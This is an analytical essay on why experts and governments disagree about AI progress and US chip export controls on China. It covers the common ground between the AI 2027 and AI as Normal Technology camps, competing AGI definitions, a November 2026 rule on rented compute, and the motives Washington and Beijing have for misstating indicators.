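The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent, in the same month that Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group calls its main disagreement with them "paradigmatic" because it expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor have likewise written in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

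In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Their joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. They think AI could match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight in 2029. So neither high benchmark scores nor failures at simple tasks would show which camp is right.

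Both camps consider AI a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have been wrong if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Signs that AI is speeding up its own development are therefore a better way to settle this dispute than benchmark scores. The camps would still disagree about the consequences at first, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to slow recursive self-improvement.

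Both camps want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. None of the eleven points concerns chip exports or China. Both camps consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good, but someone could accept that and still refuse to sell chips to a rival.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

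A threshold also depends on what its authors are counting. The dates below come from Sarma and colleagues and from FRI's 2026 panel.

| Event | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| An AI passes the tests that the forecasting site Metaculus uses for AGI | Metaculus users, early 2026 | about 2033 |
| Machines outperform humans at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | FRI's experts, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
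| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The same survey of AI researchers produced both the 2047 and 2116 dates. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the 69-year difference by the time it takes to deploy a technology, but they also note that rewording a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

A capability existing somewhere, people using it widely, and society changing as a result are three different events. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Similarly, "China has caught up" could mean that one Chinese laboratory has matched the best American model, or that Chinese factories and armed forces use models as well as American ones do. Supporters of denial usually look at whether a laboratory has matched the best model,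 while Ding would look at how well factories use AI.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### How people weigh the losses

People who agree on the forecast can also want different policies. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against innovation differently. In the break-even model, an official who put the cost of denial at 40 instead of 20 would require a 22% chance that the superweapon view is right before supporting denial, instead of 8%. Measuring Chinese chips could not show which cost is correct, because the cost depends partly on a judgement about how much a lost customer or an offended ally matters.

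Karger and colleagues found that economists and the public differed on job policies. About 72% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with more AI, but only 14% supported a job guarantee. The public supported both kinds of measure.

People who share values can also disagree about probabilities and still agree on policy. One sceptic in FRI's experiment thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Two officials with the same threshold need to resolve their disagreement only if one's estimate is above it and the other's is below.

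### Companies and forecasts

Companies have a stake in forecasts of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with money in AI could bet in prediction markets to change others' beliefs about that progress. Markets on distant events are especially vulnerable because few people trade in them. AI laboratories may also be reluctant to measure or share how much of their research AI does, because competitors could learn from the figures and regulators might act on them.

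An estimate from Nvidia or Anthropic could be right despite the company's commercial interest, so it is useful to have someone without a stake check it.

### Washington's two positions

The November 2026 rule on rented compute exposed a dispute inside the Trump administration. The Commerce Department had resisted the restrictions for some time, according to CNN reporting in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for them. Earlier that month, Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over Commerce's reluctance to name Megaspeed as a possible national security threat.

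Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months (reported by the South China Morning Post and summarised in UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*). Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid escalating tensions with China. BIS then issued the rule under its own head's name but attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this unprecedented and said the public quarrel was sending an ambiguous signal to companies, allies and China.

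Trump did not choose between the two positions. He said that one secretary "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up", but that both men were fine and that he had no plans to dismiss Lutnick. The disagreement seems to have been partly about values, since the agencies were looking at the same company but differed over how much friction with Beijing was worth accepting. Commerce has also committed itself both to promoting American technology worldwide and to keeping sensitive technology from misuse, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The department will enforce the rule it resisted, so how much the rule restricts in practice may depend on how strictly its officials handle licences.

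Congress leans towards denial, with support from both parties. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, ten months before the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. On the same day, Trump told reporters that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing". Both statements fit the current rules, but Moolenaar and Trump may draw the line between advanced and less advanced chips in different places. Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January.

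### Beijing's objections

China's foreign ministry objected to the rule itself, not the size of its limit. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", breaking understandings between the two governments and interfering in China's trade with other countries. He promised measures to protect China's "legitimate rights and interests". In those remarks he did not name any level of capability that would justify controls, so a more accurate measurement would not have resolved his objection.

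Xi Jinping was milder in Shenzhen two days later, saying that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once so that conflicts did not escalate. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said in a report carried by NDTV that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China and that nobody should have "excessive illusions". If Beijing shares his view, it has little reason to expect that meeting an American threshold would end the controls.

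The quarrel in Washington also gives Beijing a reason to negotiate with particular people rather than respond to indicators. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on the divisions and will try to preserve their relationship with Trump.

Beijing's conduct shows its aims more clearly than these statements do. It kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors. A government that wants self-sufficiency whatever Washington does would welcome an American offer to relax controls but treat it as temporary.

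### Partners under someone else's threshold

Partner governments have different interests, because a longer American lead does little for Malaysia or Brazil if their companies cannot count on getting chips. The November rule requires licences to send advanced chips to both countries but largely exempts American-owned data centres there. A Malaysian official could therefore accept the need to stop diversion and still consider the rule unfair.

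The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could help BIS find diverted chips. They could also help Malaysia argue for an end to the licence requirement, if Washington said what diversion rate would be low enough.

Ahmed and Chorev observe that most countries now seek "strategic autonomy", meaning less exposure to other countries' decisions, and expect AI to widen the gap between middle powers and great powers. They add that the leading powers will also keep depending on others. This dependence gives partners some influence over a threshold, probably more if they act together than if each negotiates for its own chips.

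### Why governments would misstate the indicators

A threshold that Washington and Beijing shared would need figures that both have reasons to hide or distort.

| Indicator | Washington's possible motives | Beijing's possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Overstate it to discourage China from racing, or understate it to win support for controls | Overstate Chinese progress to make controls look futile, or hide a breakthrough to avoid tighter ones |
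| Research feedback | Hide a speed-up that might provoke sabotage | Hide a speed-up that might bring stricter controls |
| Military effect | Hide an ability to find Chinese submarines, so that China does not change its methods | Hide an ability to find American ones for the same reason |
| China's chip output | Understate it to show that controls work, or overstate it to justify limits on chip-making tools | Overstate it, and hide how many parts are foreign |

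Suppose Washington sees a 30% chance that China can already make enough chips to defeat the controls. If Beijing would announce success whether or not it was true, hearing the announcement should leave the estimate at 30%. If independent engineers could take sample chips apart, and a false claim had only a 10% chance of passing their test, a pass would raise the estimate to about 81%. (The numbers are invented.)

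Beijing might refuse the test even if its claim were true, because the engineers would learn which suppliers and processes China relied on, and BIS could then restrict them. American laboratories would have a similar reason to refuse Chinese inspectors, who might learn how to speed up Chinese research. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a government's claim is false.

### What has narrowed disagreement

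Agreeing on a question in advance helps when the question specifies a date, what will be measured and who will measure it. METR's task measurements met those conditions, and experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026.

The wording of a forecasting question also has to match how the answers will be used. An early Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and FRI first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would be slow might still expect 20% of panelists to call it rapid. FRI revised its report after critics pointed this out. A government that based a policy trigger on the original figures would have misread how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

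Neutral measurement can also settle narrower disputes. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 and showed that its high ranking for web programming did not extend to hacking. But both institutes belong to allied governments, and Beijing has no more reason to trust them than Washington has to trust a Chinese laboratory. Both sides would find it easier to accept tests they designed together and ran on models whose weights anyone can download, because neither would have to reveal a secret.

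Long discussion has done much less to bring views together. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study spent between 25 and 100 hours each and barely converged. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, says in its subtitle that it explores the limits of the method. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. FRI thinks this is mostly because people would assume a trusted colleague had changed their mind in response to surprising new evidence. If officials behave similarly, an indicator reading that persuaded a few well-known opponents of controls might influence others more than the same reading in a government report.

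People can make some decisions without agreeing on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. The two camps behind the joint statement could likewise support audits of AI companies, because audits are useful whichever camp is right. Chip controls are harder to treat this way, because they immediately impose large costs on companies and partners who may not believe in the danger.
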